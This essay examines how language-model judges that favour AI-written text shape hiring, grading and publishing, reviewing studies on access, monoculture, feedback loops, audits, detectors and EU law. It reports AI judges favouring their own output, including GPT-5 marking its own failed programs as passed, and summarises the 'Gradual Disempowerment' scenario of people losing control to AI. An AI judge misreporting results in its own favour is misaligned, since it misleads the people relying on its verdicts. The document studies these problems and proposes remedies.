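Some people cannot use AI on equal terms, most obviously because of cost. In 2023, Freelancer.com offered its writing tool only with memberships costing at least $8.95 a month, and GPT-4 cost $20 a month. These prices are harder to afford for workers in poorer countries, and India was the most common home country on the platform. Among the workers Cui and colleagues followed over time, those with the tool already had better reputations than those without it, and bid for about nine times as many jobs per active week.

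Free chatbots reduce this disadvantage. The Dutch students' letters improved even with a free version of ChatGPT. But the tool's quality can matter, since letters by a small Llama model scored well below average in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues.

People also need enough skill to improve what the chatbot gives them, and someone who struggles to read the draft will find it hard to correct. Cui and colleagues found that most workers sent AI-written letters with little or no change, while those who had written better letters before the tool arrived spent longer editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. The extra time may not be the cause, because people may edit more carefully when a job suits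 them.

We can learn little from these experiments about languages that chatbots handle poorly. Galdin and Silbert included only jobs advertised in English, and the Dutch students had all taken degrees taught in English. An applicant writing in a language with little online text may get a clumsier draft from a chatbot, and a model judge may also be worse at reading her application.

Other applicants have AI tools but are not allowed to use them. The résumé company TopResume surveyed 600 US hiring managers, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Nearly 20 per cent said they would reject a candidate whose résumé or cover letter was AI-generated, and 14.5 per cent thought candidates should not use AI at any stage. Universities and research funders also restrict the use of AI.

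A ban on AI use that nobody can enforce mainly disadvantages those who obey it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues found that recruiters did no better than chance at telling which letters had been written with ChatGPT. Automatic detectors too often mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. If five of the ten applicants obeyed a ban and five ignored it, those who obeyed would pass 31 per cent of the time and those who ignored it 49 per cent.

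Reliable detection could remove that advantage. Suppose that all employers knew which applicants had used AI, and that one in five employers rejected those applicants outright. At such an employer, the five applicants without AI would compete only with each other for the four places, so they would pass 80 per cent of the time. Averaged over all employers, AI users would pass 0.8 × 49 ≈ 39 per cent of the time, and the others 0.8 × 31 + 0.2 × 80 ≈ 41 per cent. In a second experiment by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, 401 recruiters rated cover letters, and some were told which ones involved AI. Knowing this made no difference to their ratings on average, but it raised their ratings of the best letters written without AI. Strong writers may therefore gain if they can prove that they wrote their own letters.

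A ban also disadvantages some people more than others. Applicants who have dyslexia or are applying in a second language may need writing help more than rivals who write easily. If they obey the ban, they give up help that might have put them on equal terms.

### A gap that passes the four-fifths rule

An average such as Indeed's 41 per cent can hide large differences in use by income, sex, age, disability or first language. Suppose the pool contains two groups of the same size and ability. In group A, 65 per cent of people use AI, and in group B, 35 per cent do. These rates are invented, but half of all applicants still use AI, so the chances of passing remain 49.2 per cent with it and 30.8 per cent without. The two groups' pass rates are

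A: 0.65 × 49.2 + 0.35 × 30.8 = 42.8 per cent

B: 0.35 × 49.2 + 0.65 × 30.8 = 37.2 per cent.

Group B passes at 37.2 / 42.8 = 0.87 times the rate of group A, which satisfies the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in guidelines on how employers select staff. Under this rule, if one race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the group with the highest rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure puts the group at a disadvantage.

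It passes even though AI use makes a large difference to each individual, because both groups include AI users and non-users. The gap between the groups' pass rates is the difference in their AI use multiplied by the difference in pass rates between users and non-users, or 0.30 × 18.5 ≈ 5.5 points. With half of all applicants using AI, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if more than about 74 per cent of group A and less than about 26 per cent of group B used it.

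The four-fifths rule is a guide, and passing it does not guarantee fairness. The guidelines allow a smaller difference to count if it is statistically significant and matters in practice. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time with 500 people in each group, but very rarely with 5,000 in each. A large employer could therefore pass the rule despite clear statistical evidence of a difference.

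If we compare applicants by their use of AI instead, those without it pass at 30.8 / 49.2 = 0.63 times the rate of those with it, far below four-fifths. But the four-fifths rule does not apply to this comparison, because discrimination law protects traits such as race, sex, age and disability, not the choice of a writing tool. People can usually change their writing tool, and employers are generally free to reward differences in how people prepare their applications. The choice matters to discrimination law mainly when it correlates with a protected trait.

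Comparing groups A and B would also miss most of the people affected. In a pool of 1,000 with 400 places, the 500 people without AI would get about 154 places, 46 fewer than if the tool made no difference. Group B as a whole would get only 14 fewer than its equal share, because some of its members use AI and gain from it. People in group A who do not use AI would be as badly off as those in group B who do not, but their group's high pass rate would hide their loss.

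## How small preferences add up

Over a career, one person may face dozens of model judges in education, hiring and publishing. A mild preference could grow in four ways: several judges in a row could apply it, many institutions could use the same judge, developers could train later judges on text that earlier ones favoured, and AI advice could lead more institutions to use model judges. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but nobody has measured the whole.

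### Several gates in a row

Suppose a job applicant has to pass three model judges in turn, which assess her résumé, her cover letter and her written answers. If using AI makes her 1.23 times as likely to pass each one, she is

1.23 × 1.23 × 1.23 ≈ 1.86

times as likely to pass all three as an equally good applicant without AI. If the advantage at each gate is 1.6, the result is 4.1. These two advantages are the ends of the range that Xu and colleagues reported for shortlists, read as a comparison of chances. The table shows the share of AI users among the applicants still in the running, if half of them use AI at the start.

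| | Advantage of 1.23 | Advantage of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After one gate | 55% | 62% |
| After two gates | 60% | 72% |
| After three gates | 65% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that each gate gives the same advantage and that the decision at each gate is independent of the others. If all three gates ran the same model on the same text with the same cut-off, anyone who passed the first would pass the others, and the advantage would stay at 1.6.

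A fair selection stage later in the process would reduce AI users' advantage. AI users can pass a biased stage with slightly weaker work, as in the essay award example, so the people who pass without AI are better on average. An interviewer who can see this difference will choose them more often.

The advantage also differs between institutions. It was large in laboratory tests of résumé summaries but close to zero in real reviews of machine-learning papers. Nobody appears to have followed the same people as several models judged them, so the claim that the advantage compounds is an inference.

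Disadvantage can also build up when only one judge is biased. A student who gets lower marks because a grader favours AI-written essays has a weaker record to show an employer, even if the employer judges fairly. Laurito and colleagues draw on research into cumulative disadvantage, in which discrimination in one institution can reinforce disparities in others, sometimes across generations.

If everyone uses AI, the advantage disappears, as it did among the ten applicants for four places. Everyone would still bear the cost of using a chatbot, which Laurito and colleagues compare to a tax on taking part in the market. Someone who could not use AI would still face the full disadvantage at every stage of selection.

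### The same judge at every employer

Now suppose that someone without AI applies to ten employers and has a 31 per cent chance (4/13) of passing at each. If the ten verdicts are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject her is

(1 − 4/13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 per cent. If all ten employers run the same model on the same application with the same criteria, they are really using one verdict, and her chance of ten rejections is 69 per cent.

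| Chance of ten rejections | Independent verdicts | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 0.1% | 51% |
| Without AI | 2.5% | 69% |

Sharing a verdict does not change the average number of passes. Without AI, the average is 3.1 out of ten either way, but when the verdict is shared, 31 per cent of people pass all ten and the rest pass none.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use *algorithmic monoculture* to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field grows the same crop.

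In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to algorithms that merely share components, such as training data. To measure the effect, they divide the rate at which all the algorithms reject the same person by the rate expected if their verdicts were independent. A ratio of 1 means that the algorithms agree no more than chance predicts. In the example above, a shared verdict gives a ratio of 0.69 / 0.025, or about 28. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model to each task.

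The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that tests applicants with online games. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 jobs and trained them on how employers' current staff played. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, so several models often assessed the same results, much as several employers might read the same résumé.

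Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation for any of them. Pymetrics turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average. At that rate, only about 3 per cent of these people would have got no recommendation if the four verdicts had been independent, compared with 42 per cent if each person had received the same verdict on all four applications. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got no recommendation, but this group contained only 522 people.

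The researchers found no such excess in an earlier study by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would have been if employers had decided independently. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be similarly appealing, which gave employers less reason to agree on whom to reject.

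The pymetrics records also contain no measure of ability, so some people may have got no recommendations because they suited none of the jobs. To test this, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But in a simulation where people applied only for jobs related to their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the results had been independent of each other.

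These models judged games, not writing, so the study shows that a shared supplier can produce repeated rejection but says nothing about AI-written text.

### Would different models give different verdicts?

Employers may not avoid the problem by using different language models, because the models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

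The researchers also had 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all 20 had used one model, the figure would have been 75 per cent. Using different models therefore leaves far fewer people without interviews than using a single model, but far more than independent verdicts would. Some of these rejections may be justified, because every employer in a simulated market had the same job description and some résumés may have been a poor fit.

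The experiment did not compare AI-written résumés with human ones, but the results on adverts suggest how each preference would affect applicants. A model's preference for its own writing should largely cancel out when employers use different models, because a chatbot that matches one employer's judge will not match the next one's. A general preference for AI writing would not cancel out in the same way. Models from several developers strongly favoured GPT-4's adverts, so a single AI rewrite could help an applicant at every employer.

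### A fixed number of jobs

A candidate rejected by ten models may still find work. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, a shared judge leaves no more people without work than separate judges do. If every employer wants the same person, only one can hire her, and the others must move down the list.

They illustrate this with two employers who each hire one of three candidates. If the employers share a ranking, a given candidate comes last, and so misses out, in two of the six possible rankings. If each employer has its own ranking, that candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings. The chance of missing out is one in three in both cases.

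Hedden and Raghavan argue that sharing one algorithm may still make a particular group more or less likely to be excluded, depending on the algorithms' biases. For example, if each algorithm is biased against a different group, using several gives every group a better chance of avoiding exclusion. But if most models prefer AI-written text, people who write without AI gain little when employers use several models.

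Some critics think that having a human read an application is valuable in itself. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel, who worked on both studies of repeated rejection, argues that people rejected by every screening algorithm lose the chance to be considered by a human. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is often worth little to someone who does not get the job. This reply is weaker when the screen favours AI-written text, because a human reader might not share that preference and could correct the mistake.

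A shared judge may also benefit some applicants. When Kim and colleagues simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs, successful applicants got jobs with employers they liked better if all employers used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job when employers shared a model, but about seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random. A shared judge would therefore reduce the advantage of people who use AI to apply for many more jobs.

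### Will employers correct the bias?

An employer has a reason to replace a biased judge that leads it to hire worse people. However, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that employers can all choose the same algorithm even when they would hire better people if none of them used it.

In this invented example, three people apply to two employers, and one applicant is outstanding. Each employer hires one person, and chance decides which employer goes first. An employer's own recruiters identify the outstanding applicant half the time and otherwise rank the three at random. The algorithm identifies her 70 per cent of the time and otherwise ranks the three at random. The table shows an employer's chance of hiring her.

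| The employer uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| The algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each employer is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45.0 per cent chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 45.8 per cent if both had kept their recruiters. Two teams of recruiters assess her separately, so the second may notice what the first missed, but if the shared algorithm ranks her last, neither employer hires her.

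The loss in this example is small. The best arrangement is for each employer to use a different method, which raises the chance that somebody hires the outstanding applicant from 90 to 95 per cent. There are reasons to expect small losses in general. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that the best arrangement can at most double the total quality of hires that employers achieve by choosing for themselves, and usually improves it by much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that, in the hiring market it models, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

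These results measure the quality of the people hired, so they miss much of the harm from a preference for AI-written text. If a judge chooses between two equally good applicants by their prose style, the one who wrote without AI doesn't get the job, but the employer loses nothing and has no financial reason to change the judge. Competition would therefore correct the bias only where it led employers to hire worse people.

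If every employer rejects applicants who write without AI, none will find out how well those applicants would have worked, so employers may not notice if they are turning away good workers. Hedden and Raghavan consider such a lack of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. They simulated people choosing repeatedly between two options of unknown quality, always taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts badly, people may stop choosing it and never learn that they were wrong. This happened more often when everyone shared one record than when separate groups kept their own.

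### When favoured text trains later judges

The texts that judges select may later become training data. Suppose that 10 per cent of a collection of texts is AI-written, and a judge is *r* times as likely to keep an AI text as a human one. If *s* is the AI share before a round of selection, the share afterwards is

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + 1 − *s*).

With *r* at 1.6, the AI share rises from 10 to 15 per cent after one round and to 92 per cent after ten. With *r* at 1.23, the share reaches 47 per cent after ten rounds. It could rise faster if developers trained new judges on the selected texts and this increased *r*.

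But this assumes that nobody adds new text. If new text that is 10 per cent AI-written replaces half the collection after every round, the AI share settles at about 18 per cent, even when *r* is 1.6. Developers can also choose their training data in other ways, and people are likely to use more AI for reasons unrelated to the judge.

One step in this loop has experimental support. Xion and Nejdl found that search systems usually favoured AI text after training on it, but that such preferences were brittle and did not carry over well to other collections, which would weaken the loop. No one has run a comparable experiment with chatbots over several rounds of selecting text and training on the results.

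People could create a feedback loop even if no model is retrained. If AI-style applications do better, career advisers may recommend that style and applicants may copy it, even when they write without AI. Many applicants already report changing their style for screening software.

### Advice that spreads model judges

Chatbots could also increase the number of model judges by recommending automation. Suppose that 40 of 100 employers screen applicants with a model, and each year 10 per cent of the others start doing so. After five years, about 65 would use one. If slanted advice raised the yearly rate from 10 to 12 per cent, about 68 would, so the slant would slightly speed up a change already happening.

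Neither Trabelsi and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues asked models whether to automate a job, so it is unknown whether the slant has even this much effect.

The growing number of job applications probably does more to spread the use of models as judges than any bias in the models' advice. AI makes applications easier to send, and employers who receive more of them have a stronger reason to screen automatically, even if models give unbiased advice.

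### Do institutions come to rely less on people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes the much larger claim that people could gradually lose influence over the main systems of society, to the point of an existential catastrophe, without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile machine. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI can replace both, institutions may have less reason to respond to human needs, and ordinary incentives could push them in that direction. Kulveit also worked on the advert experiment.

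The evidence on model judges fits one part of this argument. In the shortlist example, each applicant gains by using AI, and an employer with hundreds of applications saves time by screening them with a model. One model might then write an application that another rejects, without the applicant or the employer reading it closely. This could happen without anyone intending to reduce the role of people.

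A preference for AI-written text does not by itself transfer power from people to machines. When a model favours an AI-written résumé, the job still goes to a human applicant, and the employer can change the criteria or stop using the model. Employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored proposals once a tool could write them, which suggests that people can adjust. Many readers also penalise text they know is AI-written. None of the studies measured whether people lost control over what an institution does.

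Laurito and colleagues describe a possible future closer to the claim, in which AI agents trade in markets on their own account and only they have full access to the best models. People could not then overcome their disadvantage by paying for a chatbot, and models that prefer AI-written offers would direct business to the agents. The advert experiment shows that older models had this preference, but the rest of the scenario is speculation.

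*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh for leaving out important mechanisms. Model judges that favour AI-written work could be one small mechanism, because they give people a reason to let AI write for them. To support the larger claim about disempowerment, researchers would also have to show that institutions relying on model judges become less responsive to people, and that the people affected cannot reverse the change.

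## What institutions can do

An employer or school cannot stop people from using chatbots, but it can reduce a preference for AI-written work by changing what its model judge reads, what instructions the judge gets or who makes the final decision. It then needs to check that the judge still picks the better candidate or essay, because the preference can also shrink when the judge becomes less accurate.

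### Telling the judge to ignore authorship

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies on their résumé summaries. In the first, they instructed each judge to focus on the content and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, each judge decided by vote with two small models. The table shows how strongly each judge favoured its own summaries over human ones, after correction for measured quality.

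| Judge | No remedy | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but its effect varies widely between models. GPT-4o would still pick its own summary about 80 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 about 65 per cent. An employer cannot assume that wording that worked on one model will work on another.

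Xu and colleagues designed the instruction to stop judges from recognising their own writing. The results do not show that it worked this way, because the instruction also told judges to focus on content, which may have made the difference.

An employer can also remove clues to authorship, such as file names and statements about AI use, before the model reads an application. But models often give lower scores to work labelled as AI-written, so removing the labels could increase the advantage of AI-written text.

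### What a vote with weak models does

The vote appears to work much better than the instruction, but random voting would also shrink the gap. Suppose a judge picks the AI version with probability *p*, and the two other voters toss coins. The coins agree half the time and decide the result between them. The rest of the time they cancel out and the judge decides. The AI version therefore wins with probability

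½ × ½ + ½ × *p* = ¼ + *p*/2.

This halves any gap. GPT-4o's 82 points would become 41, although the coins contain no information about the applicants.

The coins would damage good judgement in the same way. A judge that picks the stronger of two applicants 90 per cent of the time would do so only 70 per cent of the time if two coin flips also counted as votes.

The real vote cut the gaps by 60 to 71 per cent, more than it would have if the two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, had chosen at random. One possible reason is that they often agreed with each other, perhaps because both tended to pick whichever résumé came first. If they agreed 63 per cent of the time for reasons unrelated to authorship, the large judge would decide only the other 37 per cent of cases, and a gap of 82 points would fall to 30. This calculation is rough because it treats the corrected gaps as simple shares.

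One of the voting models, Llama 3.2 3B, did little better than guessing when Yang and colleagues asked it to pick the clearly better of two answers. Xu and colleagues do not report whether their vote still picked stronger applicants over weaker ones, so the vote may have removed good judgement along with bias, as drawing lots would.

### Panels of unrelated models

A panel of capable models from different developers should lose less accuracy. It can also dilute self-preference, because at most one member wrote any given text.

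Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested such a panel on computer code. Models judged whether programs had passed a series of tests with known results. When a program had failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. When five models from different families decided by majority vote, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell to about 4.

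The panel also reduced the ratio for three of its four other members. GPT-5's high ratio compares two small error rates, since 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. In a second task, which checked whether answers followed instructions such as avoiding commas, the panel brought no statistically significant improvement for any member.

Panels have limits because models make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair of sentences, 100 people had given their own answers, and the majority answer counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

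*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent judges. However many models with the same correlation joined, the panel could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. On another set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7 per cent, below its best member's 84.2 per cent. On the first set, the panel was wrong about 9 per cent of the time even when all nine models agreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

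A majority vote can strengthen a preference that all the judges share, which is a more serious problem for an institution worried about human writers. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, models chose GPT-4's adverts over human ones 89 per cent of the time. If five judges each did so independently, the AI advert would win a majority vote 99 per cent of the time. Real judges tend to agree with one another, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the vote would not help the human sellers.

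### Rewriting every entry in one style

If style drives the preference, an institution could have a model rewrite every entry in the same style before judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that this cut self-preference by about 60 per cent in two Llama models, but the result may depend on which model does the rewriting.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explain their answers. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the judging model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

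Judges were less likely to pick their own wrong answers after Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in each judge's explanation with synonyms. The same change had much less effect when models judged other models' answers, so poorer wording is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. The researchers then had each judge rewrite the rival answer in the judge's style, expecting a larger improvement, but the judges favoured their own wrong answers more. The researchers suggest that once the styles matched, the judges went by which answer they agreed with.

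Agreement should matter less for résumés, which mostly state facts about different people. But all the answers in this experiment came from AI, so it does not show whether rewriting helps people who write without AI. Rewriting also adds a model call for every entry, and the model may add or drop a fact. Rewriting would be a poor remedy for essays because it would erase the writing the teacher is supposed to mark.

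Removing formatting is easier and safer. *Judging the Judges* reports that four of five models strongly preferred text with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97 per cent of the time, while two human readers chose it 57 per cent of the time on average. An institution can convert every entry to plain text before judging, unless the layout carries information, as a table does. This will narrow the gap between AI and human text only if the AI entries have more formatting than the human ones.

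### Judging one criterion at a time

When a judge gives an overall verdict, a pleasing style may influence how it assesses an answer's other qualities. Yang and colleagues had four models with strong self-preference compare answers separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall.

Self-preference fell by 31.5 per cent on average, and the models identified clearly better answers about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9 per cent. The other three models must have improved by only about 10 to 19 per cent, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. A simpler remedy, asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

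Pombal and colleagues tested rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, which a judge applies to one answer at a time. Self-preference was much milder with a rubric than when a judge compared two answers, but it persisted even when a computer program could check every criterion. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 too high, after accounting for a panel's scores and GPT-5's general strictness.

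Models favoured themselves more on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy, and more on criteria that described a fault than on criteria that described a strength. In the test on following instructions, dropping criteria that the judges often disagreed on reduced the bias.

These experiments compared AI text with other AI text, so the remedies might help human writers less. A rubric's stated criteria can also favour AI-written work. In the study by Park and Han, correct spelling and a formal tone accounted for much of the AI essays' lead. A school that wants those features to count for less has to give them fewer marks, whether a person or a model does the grading.

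### Asking for facts instead of prose

An employer could ask applicants for less free text. A form could collect job titles, dates, qualifications and tasks, leaving little prose for a chatbot to improve. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) includes an example résumé in this format, with numbered jobs and a short list of standard tasks under each.

The blind test by Chae and colleagues indirectly supports this approach because, after corrections, models showed no overall preference for their own selections of ready-made sentences. But a simple classifier could still identify which of ten models had made a selection in 50.7 per cent of cases. A chatbot could likewise help an applicant decide which tasks to list, even if it wrote none of them.

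Nobody appears to have measured how much a structured form narrows the gap between applicants who use AI and those who don't. The form would also suit some people badly, such as those with unusual careers or a long break to explain. If the employer uses a model to extract the facts from ordinary résumés, the model may extract more from AI-written ones, and the bias could return at an earlier stage.

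A form might also protect applicants from a bias towards people who are enthusiastic about AI. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés to express different attitudes to AI, while keeping the qualifications the same. Seven models compared versions of the same résumé in both orders. All seven preferred the enthusiast to the sceptic, although the sceptic was familiar with AI and only stressed checking its output and keeping people responsible for decisions. GPT-4o chose the enthusiast more often than the sceptic, by 81 percentage points. In six of the seven models, the sceptic also lost by more than 9 points to a candidate who did not mention AI.

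The researchers propose telling the model to assess candidates' attitudes to AI separately from their merit, and report that this works better than standard instructions. When different candidates competed, their qualifications mattered more than their attitudes to AI, so the bias should matter most when candidates are similar.

### Work samples and human review

An applicant's skill is easier to judge from a *work sample*, a short task taken from the job. An accountant might look for errors in a set of accounts. Similarly, a student might explain an essay's argument to the teacher. A supervised task shows what a person can do without AI. If the job allows AI, the employer can let every candidate use the same tool, which removes differences in access.

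Work samples take time to design and mark, and unpaid tasks put off applicants who have little time. Employers therefore usually set work samples only after screening, when a model may already have rejected some of the best people. An employer could instead set a very short task for everyone, or use the model only to check requirements such as a licence.

Human reviewers can look for the model's mistakes with fairly little work by reading a random sample of the applications it rejected. If 5 per cent of rejected applicants deserved to pass, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers should not see the model's score first, because it may influence their own. Reviewers judging quality should also not know who or what wrote each text, because people may penalise work they believe AI wrote.

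### AI detectors

An *AI detector* is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. A school may need one to enforce a ban on AI, but where AI use is allowed, a flag is not a reason to reject anyone. A detector also does not correct a biased grader. If a grader adds 3 undeserved marks to every AI-written essay, those marks remain after a detector flags the essay.

Early detectors were unfair to many people who wrote in a second language. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61 per cent of the essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary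 tend to write more predictably. When ChatGPT replaced plain words in the essays with richer ones, the error rate fell to about 12 per cent, so innocent students could protect themselves from suspicion by using AI.

These results come from detectors from early 2023, and newer ones can be much more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an openly available one. The best, Pangram, could catch nearly all of the AI text while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5 per cent of human texts. The openly available detector did worst.

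The accuracy of today's AI detectors depends on the product, the length of the text, the writer and the chatbot, so no single figure describes it. A detector with a low average error rate can still be wrong more often about second-language writers' work. Text with mixed authorship is even harder to classify. If a student writes a draft and uses a chatbot only to correct its grammar, a detector may label the draft AI-written.

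Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations when few people use AI. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that catches 95 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of human ones. The table shows the results for different numbers of AI essays, and for a worse detector that wrongly flags 5 per cent of human essays.

| AI essays | Human text wrongly flagged | AI essays caught | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
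|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 19 | 4.9 | 21% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | 32% |

Before relying on an AI detector, a school could test it on essays its students wrote before chatbots were common, and report the results separately for second-language writers. When the detector flags an essay, it is better to look at the student's notes and drafts, or discuss the essay with the student, than to treat the flag as proof of cheating.

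### An audit that a school or employer could run

An institution can test whether its own system favours AI-written work by having it judge human and AI versions of the same applications or essays. The human versions should date from before ChatGPT's release, and at least two chatbots should produce the AI versions, including one from the system's developer and one from another developer. If the system favours both chatbots' versions equally, self-preference is unlikely to be the main cause.

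The AI versions must contain the same facts as the originals. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) provides a prompt that tells a model to rephrase a résumé without adding or removing qualifications, and to keep its length within 10 per cent of the original. A person should still check the results and discard any pair whose facts differ. Chen and Xiao (2026) used an automatic check for the same purpose in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*.

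The institution then runs every version through its full process, in both orders if the judge compares texts directly. People who do not know which versions are AI-written should assess the same texts, each reading only one version of any text. Their verdicts show how much of the AI versions' advantage comes from better writing.

The institution should decide how large a bias it will accept before it looks at any results. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever bias it finds. Suppose an employer sets a tolerance of 2 percentage points, tests 400 pairs and gets these invented results.

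| | Only the AI version passes | Only the human version passes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 36 | 12 | 6 points |
| Human recruiters | 10 | 6 | 1 point |

The model gives AI versions an advantage of (36 − 12) / 400, or 6 percentage points, and the recruiters give them 1 point. The 5-point difference is the estimated bias. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points.

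The employer should accept the system only if the whole interval lies below 2 points, so this one fails. A small audit can easily miss a bias, so finding no significant difference does not show that the system is fair. With similar rates of disagreement, the employer would need about 1,500 pairs to narrow the interval to 2 points either side of the estimate. Most schools and small firms could not run an audit that large alone, but a software supplier or a group of colleges could share the cost.

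Human ratings are the most expensive part of this audit. Yang and colleagues spent $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human raters would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. But models cannot replace the human raters here, because they may share the preference the audit is meant to detect.

The audit also has to test whether the system recognises good candidates, since a judge that chose at random would show no preference for AI text. *Can AI Judge You?* describes a suitable method, which starts with a résumé that meets every requirement of a job and edits its qualifications. A sound judge should at least shortlist the original résumé. A system that passes this test still needs the paired audit, because Chen and Xiao found that a model could be good at identifying stronger candidates and still change its decisions when the same evidence was presented differently.

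A school can use the same method with old essays, as long as the AI versions keep the original argument. It might set its tolerance at 1 mark out of 100, or lower if many students are close to a grade boundary. Schools and employers should repeat the audit when the supplier changes the model or when they add a remedy.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI in hiring and education mostly cover discrimination against protected groups, transparency and human oversight. None of the main rules described here specifically forbids favouring AI-written text.

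The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the systems involved. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide admission to education or evaluate learning outcomes. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Employers and schools that use the systems must inform the people affected and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

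These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and education, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

When the duties apply, they may cover authorship bias only indirectly. The Act's rules on biased data focus on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and on discrimination that EU law already prohibits. People who write without AI are not a protected group. The duty of accuracy may be more useful, because a grader that awards marks for AI-style phrasing is measuring the wrong thing. Regulators and courts have not yet decided whether the duty covers this.

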